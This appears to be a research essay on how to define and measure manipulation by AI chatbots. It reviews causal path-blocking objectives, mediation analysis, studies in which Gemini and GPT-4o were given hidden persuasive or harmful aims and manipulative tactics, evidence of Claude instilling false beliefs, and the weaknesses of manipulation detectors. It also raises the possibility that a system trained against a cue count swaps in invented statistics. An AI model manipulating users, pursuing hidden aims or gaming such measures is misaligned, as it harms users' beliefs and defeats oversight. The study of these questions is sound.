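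Marking a smaller part of her mind as delicate doesn't help much. If her opinion of the operation is delicate and her knowledge of the tables is not, the system could still change her opinion by changing her knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues therefore cut that route as well. The designer could instead reward knowledge directly, for example by basing the reward on the patient's score on a quiz about the tables. The system would then gain by teaching her, and her decision would not affect its reward. That seems a good objective for a medical adviser, but it doesn't fit a system whose job is to recommend something.

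The patient may still end up frightened. Suppose the system has to tell her the diagnosis and earns a small bonus for keeping the conversation short. The shortest wording may also be the most terrifying, in which case the system frightens her as a side effect of saving time, even though it has no incentive to influence her fear. Farquhar and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which the content that most interests someone, given their existing worldview, also happens to radicalise them.

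### Two routes to the same belief

The obvious refinement is to treat the patient's reasoning and her fear as separate variables, each on its own route from the doctor's message to her belief. We can then block only the route through fear, by holding her fear at the level she would have felt if the doctor had said nothing.

We assume for now that the two effects add together. The doctor who handed over the tables and then frightened her produced 0.20 through reasoning and 0.30 through fear. The lesson produced its whole effect through reasoning.

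| | Through reasoning | Through fear | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Tables, then a fright | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Both rows have the same starting belief, final belief and belief warranted by the tables, but different scores for fear. If a system earns reward only for the change through reasoning, the lesson earns 0.50 and the other approach earns 0.20, with or without the fright. The system still has an incentive to teach because a path runs from the message through reasoning and belief to the reward. If someone could measure these two columns, this would be a much better measure than any distance between mental states.

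### When fear and evidence work together

The combined effect of two causes often differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that the evidence alone would raise the patient's belief by 0.20 and the fear alone by 0.10, but that together they raise it by 0.50. Perhaps she gives the evidence more weight when she is frightened, and the fear affects her more when evidence supports it. The separate effects account for 0.30 of the change, and the remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present.

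How much of the change we credit to the fear depends on the order in which we add the fear and the evidence. Fear gets 0.30 if we add it after the evidence, but only 0.10 if we add it first, which leaves 0.40 for the evidence. Removing each one in turn doesn't settle the split either. Her belief would have changed by 0.30 less without the fear and 0.40 less without the evidence, which adds up to 0.70, but the whole change was only 0.50. Averaging the two orders gives fear 0.20 and evidence 0.30, which adds up correctly, but adding or removing either one would not have changed her belief by its averaged amount.

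There is no unique way to attribute the 0.20. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, discuss the simpler case of an effect that runs partly through one intermediate variable and partly around it, and call the choice between the two ways of dividing it "somewhat arbitrary" in many contexts. They count 24 valid ways to divide the total when there are two intermediate variables and one can affect the other, as in the patient's case if fear also changes how well she reasons. With three such variables there are 40,320.

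Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, report interactions as separate terms. In the patient's case, the term for evidence and fear together is her belief with both, minus her belief with each alone, plus her belief with neither:

$$0.80 - 0.50 - 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.20$$

This is the most honest way to present the result, but it leaves the designer to decide whether to penalise the 0.20.

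She can avoid that decision if she only wants to remove the incentive. Training with fear held at its default level credits the system with 0.20, the effect of the evidence on a calm patient, so the system gains nothing by frightening the patient. The division matters for scoring a conversation that has already happened and for penalising the fear in it. The default still matters in training, though. If the diagnosis had already terrified the patient before the doctor spoke, she would have started at 0.40 and the same evidence would have taken her to 0.80, with the whole increase of 0.40 counted as reasoning.

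### What experiments cannot separate

The numbers in the example would be easy to estimate if doctors could give patients evidence and fear separately. One group would get the tables, another the fright, a third both and a fourth neither. But many messages frighten people because of the evidence in them. The statistic "a third of patients die within a year" is itself frightening. To find out what it does through reasoning alone, we need to know what the patient would believe if she had thought about the sentence but felt as calm as if she had never heard it, and she is never in that condition.

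Pearl uses the aspirin example to explain the same difficulty. Researchers can't find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take on the drug without giving him the drug, and then he is no longer untreated. They can sometimes estimate averages over many people, but only by assuming, roughly, that once they have allowed for people's measured characteristics, nothing else affects both the intermediate variable and the outcome. An unmeasured nervous temperament that makes someone both easier to frighten and readier to accept surgery would break that assumption.

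Even when there are no hidden causes, experiments can't always determine an action's effect along particular routes. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) worked out exactly when this is impossible. Call a route open if we want to count its effect and blocked if we don't. Suppose an open route leads from the action to some variable, and both an open route and a blocked route lead from that variable to the outcome. Then the effect along the open routes can't be determined, even by an experimenter who can set every variable in the diagram.

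One of their examples is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and by leading to treatment with antibiotics, which also affect survival. No experiment can isolate the effect AZT would have if antibiotics affected survival only as they would have without AZT, because that effect includes pneumonia's direct influence on survival but excludes its influence through antibiotics.

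Comprehension has the same role here as pneumonia. The patient has to understand the sentence before she can reason about it, and usually before it can frighten her. The open route runs message → comprehension → reasoning → belief, and the blocked one runs message → comprehension → fear → belief. Because both routes go through comprehension before they split, the effect through reasoning can't be determined. Leaving comprehension out of the diagram doesn't solve the problem, because her reasoning and fear would still vary together for a reason the diagram doesn't show.

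Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify the effects their method needs, but they point out that a simulation can, because a designer can rerun the same simulated person with one causal route switched off. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* offers a simulated listener that might suit this purpose. It represents a person's related beliefs as a small network, breaks each message into claims, scores each claim for logic, emotion and authority, and updates the network. A language model judging how human the listeners seemed gave it 81.3 out of 100, compared with 80.0 for real participants and 64.7 for an ordinary language model playing the part.

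But the researchers built one simulated person to respond to logic, another to emotion and a third to authority. In 32 real conversations, neither logical nor emotional content was clearly associated with how far people's beliefs shifted, while appeals to authority were associated with smaller shifts. The pattern was the same in 750 conversations from an earlier study. If a designer switched off the emotional route in such a simulator, the result would depend mostly on how strong the researchers had made that route.

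### Looking for the routes in people

Researchers have tried to trace these routes in real listeners, usually by measuring what the messages contain. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, experimenters assigned the models' prompts at random, then compared the average number of factual claims each prompt produced with people's attitudes afterwards. Random assignment rules out the possibility that people who were easier to persuade happened to draw out more claims. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the claims, because a prompt that makes a model give more facts may also change its tone.

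*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations in which AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, uses data from 658 people to compare five routes at once: facts and evidence, sources and experts, rapport, empathy about harms, and stories or examples. For each route, the study estimates how much further belief fell when there was one standard deviation more of it. The coefficient for facts and evidence was clearly larger than those for rapport, empathy and stories. It was the largest of the five in 86.5% of resamples, but its lead over sources and experts was small enough to be due to chance.

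These results are good news for anyone who hopes such conversations work through evidence. But the five routes are strategies used in a conversation, which don't show how a listener responded to them. A person who checks whether a statistic supports the conclusion and one who is simply impressed by the number of statistics would both add to the coefficient for facts.

The answer can also depend on which routes the researchers include. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) examined why the language model Claude was more persuasive than people who had an incentive to persuade. Message length seemed to explain part of the advantage when analyzed alone, but it was no longer significant once the analysis included competing explanations. Emphatic words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" explained part of the advantage. The emotional content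 of the messages had no significant effect on persuasion, so a measure that blocked only emotional routes would probably have flagged little in these messages, whether they were true or deceptive.

### Opening up a machine that changes its mind

Many of the practical obstacles disappear when the listener is a language model. Researchers can run the same model on the same question with and without a persuasive passage, then copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other. This comes close to carrying out Pearl's imaginary experiment.

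Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, did this with multiple-choice questions. They chose questions that the models answered correctly on their own but got wrong after reading a passage in favour of a wrong answer. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity from the run without the passage, and checked whether the correct answer came back. Most replacements made almost no difference, but replacing the activity of a few *attention heads*, the parts of a model that pass information from one word to another, made a large difference.

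Sun and colleagues worked backwards from these heads and found that heads in earlier layers pick up keywords from the passage, such as the name of the wrong answer. The earlier heads change a single internal feature, which controls which option the later heads attend to and copy into the answer. The researchers tested each step by intervening on it and found the same mechanism in four families of models. The copying heads don't weigh evidence, even though some of the passages were logical appeals. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) gives weaker evidence in the same direction, because attention alone doesn't show what caused the answer. In the final layer of one small model, each word fragment in an argument's conclusion received an average of 0.63% of the attention, against 0.03% for each fragment of the explanation.

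This is the clearest causal path from message to answer in these studies, and it looks a lot like bypassing reason. But Sun and colleagues traced only passages that persuaded models of wrong answers. A sound argument that corrected a model's mistake might use the same heads. If it did, blocking the route would make the model harder to mislead but also harder to correct, which is the same problem the patient had with a single belief variable. The next experiment should compare good and bad arguments for the same answer. Its results still might not apply to people, who may change their minds differently from these models.

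### Deciding which routes to block

Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to decide which variables count as reasoning. Trust is hard to classify. A patient who believes her doctor because he has usually been right is responding to evidence, but one who believes him because he sounds confident may not be. A causal diagram with a single variable for trust has to open or block both paths together. In the conspiracy study, appeals to sources and experts may have worked about as well as facts, so whether most of the influence looks rational could depend on how trust is classified.

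Law and fairness research face a similar choice. Pearl notes that in a dispute over sex discrimination in hiring, the court asks whether sex affected the decision directly, not whether it did so through the applicants' qualifications. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) measures the effect of an attribute on a decision along chosen pathways, but somebody must choose them first. For hiring, a court or legislature can at least make that choice and publish it. No institution has the job of ruling on whether a patient's fear is a proper part of her thinking. Farquhar and colleagues also call the choice of what is delicate a complicated ethical decision, and they add that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables.

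Some of the worst influence works entirely through a person's own reasoning. A doctor who invents a survival rate relies on his patient to reason from it, and so does one who shows her only three favourable studies out of ten. Both would score zero on a measure of fear. Gorin's James, whose arguments are sound, also relies on his cousin's reasoning and would get the same score. A diagram of the cousin's mind would look the same if the arguments came from the tutor who has no interest in the money.

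A diagram of what the speaker stands to gain can distinguish James from the tutor. For James, a path runs from the arguments through his cousin's belief and death to the inheritance, while the tutor gains nothing from the death. If an AI system were in James's position, its designer could treat the user's survival as delicate, so that the system got no reward through that path. But she would have to think of that danger beforehand, just as the robot's designer had to think of the vase.

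## Measuring manipulative conduct and belief change separately

Nobody can yet trace how a message affects a real person's reasoning and fear, so researchers who test chatbots on people rely on two cruder measurements. They check what the chatbot wrote for suspicious tactics (a process-based measure), and they ask people what they believe before and after the conversation (a state-based measure). A few recent studies have taken both measurements from the same conversations, and the two often disagree. One measure therefore can't stand in for the other, as it could if manipulation always changed people's beliefs more than honest argument did.

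### Two sets of instructions

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants. The experiments covered each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). The chatbot was Gemini 3 Pro.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they might say whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works quickly but leaves some people groggy and a slower one that doesn't. Two thirds then talked to the chatbot for at least five exchanges, while the rest read one-sided cards. Afterwards,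 everyone gave their view again, and the researchers asked them to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were invented.

Both versions of the chatbot had a hidden goal of winning the participant over to one side. One also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. The other had no such instructions and was told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

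The researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. On their view, manipulation harms people as a *process* even when it fails, because it tries to subvert their ability to think for themselves. It causes a harmful *outcome* only if it changes what they believe or do, and the change is bad for them. To measure the process, the researchers counted *manipulative cues*, features of a message that raters treat as signs of manipulation. They took eight from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, after asking outside experts which ones most threaten people's ability to deliberate:

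- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or maligning some other group
- making someone doubt the people and institutions around her
- making someone doubt her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A second language model read the chatbot's responses and marked the cues. It did this only for public policy, the subject on which the researchers had checked its accuracy. The chatbot used at least one cue in 30.3% of its responses when it had orders to, and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. Fear, guilt and blaming other groups were the most common. Yet the two versions had very similar effects:

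| Public policy | Orders to use cues | Goal only | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses containing a cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | not measured |
| People who became much surer of their view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| People who switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| People who signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| People who gave up part of their bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |

"Much surer" means someone moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale. The "much surer" row covers people who were neutral or already leaned the chatbot's way. People who started on the other side are in the next row.

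None of the differences between the two chatbots in this table is statistically significant, but the extra manipulation may still have had an effect. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% interval for the difference in switching of about 3 points fewer to about 10 points more, and 10 points would be a large effect. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cues either, because the instructions for the goal-only version also forbade deception.

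The goal-only version also produced manipulative cues, in 8.8% of its responses, so the experiment compares a lower rate of manipulation with a higher one. If each conversation had five responses and cues appeared at random, 37% of conversations would contain at least one cue, compared with 84% at the higher rate. The true figures depend on how long people talked and how the cues clustered.

### Where the orders made a difference

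In finance and health, instructing the chatbot to use cues did change some beliefs. Among people who were neutral or already leaned the chatbot's way on the two funds, 49% became much surer when it had those instructions, compared with 42% when it had only the goal. In health the figures were 59% and 50%, and the share of people who switched supplements was 55% with the instructions and 41% without them. All three differences are significant. The instructions did not significantly affect what people did in any of the three subjects.

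These results don't establish that manipulative cues affect people's health choices but not their politics, because the researchers didn't count cues in the health conversations. Participants also rated the goal-only health chatbot as less knowledgeable (2.8 against 3.3 out of 5) and less helpful than the other version, so the difference in health choices may have arisen because it seemed a worse adviser.

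Comparisons between finance and health depend heavily on the baseline. The researchers report their results as *odds ratios*, which divide the odds of an outcome after talking to the chatbot by the odds after reading the cards. For becoming much surer, the chatbot with orders had a ratio of 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health. It therefore looks far more powerful in finance, although it made a larger share of people much surer in health. The ratios differ so much because the cards alone made 17% of readers much surer in finance and 58% in health. The researchers acknowledge that stronger health cards may explain part of the difference, and suggest that people trusted these cards more because they appeared to be reviews from other users.

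The comparison between countries has a similar weakness. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, they were less likely to become surer of their views but more likely to act on them. But these comparisons pool people who talked to the chatbot with people who read the cards, so they may show how readily people in each country change their minds or give up a bonus rather than how they respond to manipulation.

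The researchers call their outcome measure *persuasive* efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy, explaining that it records whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour after a conversation that may have contained both manipulative cues and ordinary persuasion. This name seems right. If someone turns against facial recognition after hearing accounts of real wrongful arrests and an exaggerated warning about a police state, she counts as one switch. The score can't show which of the two changed her mind or whether switching was bad for her.

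### Cues that accompanied failure

The researchers also checked whether particular cues were associated with particular outcomes. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely than others to end with the participant agreeing with the chatbot or acting on its advice. Conversations in which the chatbot maligned another group, or cast doubt on sources such as the news media, were more likely to change beliefs in the direction the chatbot was promoting.

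This doesn't mean that guilt trips backfire, because the researchers assigned instructions at random but not cues. The chatbot may have tried guilt mostly on people who were already resisting it. Similarly, someone who already distrusts the news may invite the chatbot to agree with her and also be easier to persuade. The researchers did not correct for the number of associations they tested, and they revised the associations after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. A better study would assign the cues at random, so that some people hear an argument with a guilt trip and others hear the same argument without one.

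### Detectors that don't predict belief change

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested the relation between tactics and effects more directly. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations in which 1,035 people from the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on matters such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the user depend on it or spend money unnecessarily. In others it had a hidden *prosocial* aim, such as encouraging the user to rely on herself or pointing out cheaper options. The rest had no hidden aim. Some versions of the chatbot also knew the user's personality, values and circumstances.

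Each person rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking. The lonely person, for instance, rated the claim that AI can provide emotional support. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o score every conversation using instructions from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation, deception and persuasion. This produced nine scores, which they compared with the size of each person's belief shift.

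Eight of the nine had almost no relationship with it, with correlations between −0.049 and 0.039 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The exception, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot had been, had a correlation of 0.137. That is statistically significant but very weak, since it corresponds to about 2% of the variation between people.

The correlations may be low partly because Shen and colleagues used the absolute size of the shift, so a person who moved 20 points towards the chatbot's aim got the same score as someone who moved 20 points away. The average shift was 3.3 points, with a standard deviation of about 22 and a median near zero. Some of that spread probably comes from people placing the slider differently the second time, which no detector could predict from the conversation.

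Even a perfect detector of manipulation might have failed the test. Its scores would rise with the size of the belief shift only if manipulation moved people further than honest advice did, and there is no general reason to expect that. Shen and colleagues accept that the detectors may be good at finding deceptive language, but they regard this as a separate task from predicting how far someone's belief will move. One could test the detectors on detection itself by checking whether they separate the conversations with hidden harmful aims from the rest.

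### The case for auditing belief change

Shen and colleagues conclude that safety work should move from detecting tactics towards "belief impact auditing", which means measuring how far AI systems change what people think. They argue that subtle steering can change someone's beliefs substantially without triggering any existing detector. An audit would detect the change whatever caused it.

Such an audit could be cheaper than surveying users, because language models can partly predict shifts from a transcript. Shen and colleagues showed four models each conversation and the person's initial rating, then asked them to predict the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Part of that correlation may come from the initial rating, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up. GPT-4o underestimated the average shift, while Gemini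 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 overestimated it. Adding personal details about the user didn't reliably improve the predictions. All four models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so newer models may predict better.

The size of a change in belief doesn't show whether anyone did anything wrong. A chatbot with a prosocial aim that talks a user out of an expensive subscription may change her belief as much as one that talks her into it. Shen and colleagues' framework distinguishes whether an influence is manipulation from whether it is wrong. Whether it is wrong can depend on how vulnerable the user was, whether she can undo what she did, and how much power the system had over her. An audit of belief change can't settle either question, and it also misses failed attempts. A chatbot that tries to frighten a hundred sceptical volunteers and changes none of their beliefs would pass the audit,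 although it might do great harm to someone more easily frightened.

Still, an audit could help investigators decide where to look. A chatbot that moves a million people two points towards one party deserves attention even if every transcript looks harmless. The direction of the shift matters at least as much as its size here, which is why DeliberationBench compares shifts with those in deliberative polls. But it would be a mistake to use the audit to decide whether a system is manipulative, or to train a system to minimize its audit score.

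### Facts that need not be true

Manipulative cues are mostly emotional or social, but much of what changes people's beliefs in these conversations looks like information. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the main driver of political persuasion was the number of facts in a chatbot's messages, which mattered more than personalising the messages or using a larger model. The most persuasive models and prompts also tended to be the least accurate, so this finding is not reassuring.

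Counting facts would be a poor way to measure rational persuasion. Suppose one chatbot makes ten claims about a tax, all true, and another makes twenty, six of them false. A count of facts would rank the second higher because it makes fourteen true claims, even though it also makes six false ones. A count of emotional cues might not flag either chatbot.

In Costello and colleagues' experiment with conspiracy theories, a chatbot moved belief about as far when arguing for a theory as when arguing against one, despite telling many more falsehoods in its favour. The similar shifts do not show that falsehoods make little difference. The experimenters had allowed the chatbot to invent evidence, and the paper's title states that AI promotes conspiracies effectively unless it is truth-constrained. Invented evidence therefore seems to account for much of the shift towards the theories, whereas the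 chatbot had plenty of real evidence to use against them.

The similarity of the shifts mostly shows that people respond during a conversation to how good the evidence *appears*. A made-up statistic and a real one can appear equally good to someone who cannot check them. If anything, the equal shifts suggest that listeners in both groups reasoned in much the same way, and that the main difference was what the chatbot told them. A fact-checker can find that difference without knowing anything about the listeners' minds.

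### Learning a value or being talked into one

Fact-checking is less useful when people change their values. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of about 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models read and classified the conversations. The researchers wanted to know how often Claude led people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

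They first rated each conversation for its *potential* to do these things. For values, the potential is high when a user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot and it issues verdicts instead of helping her work out what she cares about. In one common pattern, users asked whether they had been wrong in a quarrel with a partner, and the chatbot declared the partner manipulative or told the user to leave the relationship. This measure is process-based because it depends on how the user reached a judgment, not on what the judgment was. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

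The researchers then looked for evidence that the distortion had happened, which meant separating it from moral learning. Under their rules, a user has learned something if she reflects on the chatbot's point of view, works it into her own thinking and feels that the result represents her values, even if she has changed her position. Her values are distorted only if she adopted a value because of the chatbot and later regrets or disowns it because of the chatbot's influence.

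Suppose a woman has always believed that a good daughter looks after her father at home. After several long conversations with a chatbot, she decides that a care home is acceptable. If she argued back, thought it over and now feels at peace with the decision, she has learned something. If she changed her mind on learning that she had been wrong to think care homes were dangerous, the change counts as an appropriate correction under the rules. If she returns a week later and writes that the chatbot talked her into something that isn't who she is, her values were distorted.

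The rules describe moral learning sensibly and don't treat every change of values as damage. But their test for distortion depends on regret, so it misses the most successful manipulation, which the person never regrets. If the chatbot had flattered and pressured her into the decision and she never saw anything wrong with that, the classifier would record "unknown" at best. Conversely, if the chatbot had argued fairly and her brother later shamed her into saying it had led her astray, the classifier might count her as a victim. The rules also list "you convinced me", as opposed to "I've decided", as a sign of distortion, although people often say that after hearing a good argument.

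Sharma and colleagues found no case of actual value distortion in the 1.5 million conversations, but this is weak evidence that such distortion is rare. They had no confirmed example with which to check that the classifier could detect it. The classifier also processed only one conversation at a time, and someone who regrets a change of values may never go back to tell the chatbot. The researchers warn against reading the result as evidence that such distortion doesn't happen.

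Their results for beliefs show how much it can matter whether a measure requires regret. They counted a belief as distorted if it was false and the user had clearly adopted it because of the chatbot, whether or not the user regretted it. They found this in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,000. Most of these users went on believing what they had been told. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, people with distorted beliefs gave more favourable ratings than average, so a measure based on users' approval would have rewarded the chatbot for the false beliefs. People whose actions had gone against their values gave less favourable ratings, as expected, since that category required regret.

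### How far to trust a list of cues

Compared with all this, counting cues has advantages. A developer can do it before releasing a system and repeat it cheaply, without waiting for anyone to be harmed or to complain. It can also detect failed attempts at manipulation. But whether the count is meaningful depends first on the language model that does the counting.

In the DeepMind study, the judge agreed with outside experts on 94.8% of clear cases, but with ordinary human raters on only 57.3% of a harder set. The researchers built the harder set from responses that an earlier judge had flagged, so it contained no obviously innocent messages, and the judge would do better on a typical conversation. They also measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On a small number of hard cases, the experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with ordinary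 raters. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge has learned something closer to the experts' view, but 0.15 is still very low, and it isn't clear that borderline messages have a settled answer for the judge to learn.

However, the judge probably doesn't raise many false alarms, since it flagged 1.9% of responses in simulated conversations where the chatbot only had to help someone reach a decision. When the chatbot had a hidden goal but no orders to manipulate, the judge flagged 22.3%. The difference suggests that the goal made the chatbot more manipulative.

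The judge in Sharma and colleagues' study warrants similar caution. Its severity ratings matched a human's exactly in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. But there were only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a judge that rated every case "mild" would also be within one level on all but the severe cases.

A harder problem is that the definitions of the cues include the judgment the judge is supposed to make. An appeal to fear counts only if it stirs up *excessive* emotion by exaggerating or inventing a danger. Urgency has to be false, and blame has to be unfair. These qualifications keep honest warnings from counting as manipulation, but they also mean the judge often can't decide from the transcript alone. "You should decide by Friday" is false urgency if the surgeon is free for weeks, but useful information if he is about to go on leave. Telling someone to distrust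 a website might protect her from fraud or cut her off from good advice.

The count also depends on whether the users are simulated or real. When told to manipulate, the chatbot used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its responses to simulated users and 30.3% of its responses to real people. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how the two kinds of user behave, although they could also prompt the chatbot more aggressively when no real person could be hurt. A developer who tests only on simulated users could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a chatbot uses these cues with real people.

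Finally, much manipulation contains none of the eight cues. Of the patient's four afternoons, the list could detect the scare but not the frame, because it doesn't cover misleading wording. It would also miss a calm lie about a survival rate, or a doctor who shows her only three favourable studies out of ten. The longer list in Shen and colleagues' framework includes framing, defaults and flattery, so it would catch more manipulation. But it would also flag more good advice, because it includes appeals to authority and to hope, and an honest doctor may well tell his patient that most specialists recommend the operation and that she could be hiking again by summer.

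The hidden goal isn't on the list either. In the DeepMind experiments, every response from both versions of the chatbot served an aim the participant didn't know about. The researchers define manipulation partly as subverting honesty and transparency, so arguably far more than 8.8% of the goal-only responses were manipulative. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which hidden aims alone steered people towards harmful choices nearly as effectively as explicit psychological tactics did.

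This matters most if a developer uses the list in training. A system that loses reward for each cue will probably learn to avoid the cues, and the policy experiments suggest it might lose little persuasiveness by doing so. Fewer guilt trips would be welcome in any case, but the system might replace them with better arguments or with invented statistics. The cue count would be the same either way, so the developer would have to check the system's claims and omissions to find out which it had learned to use.
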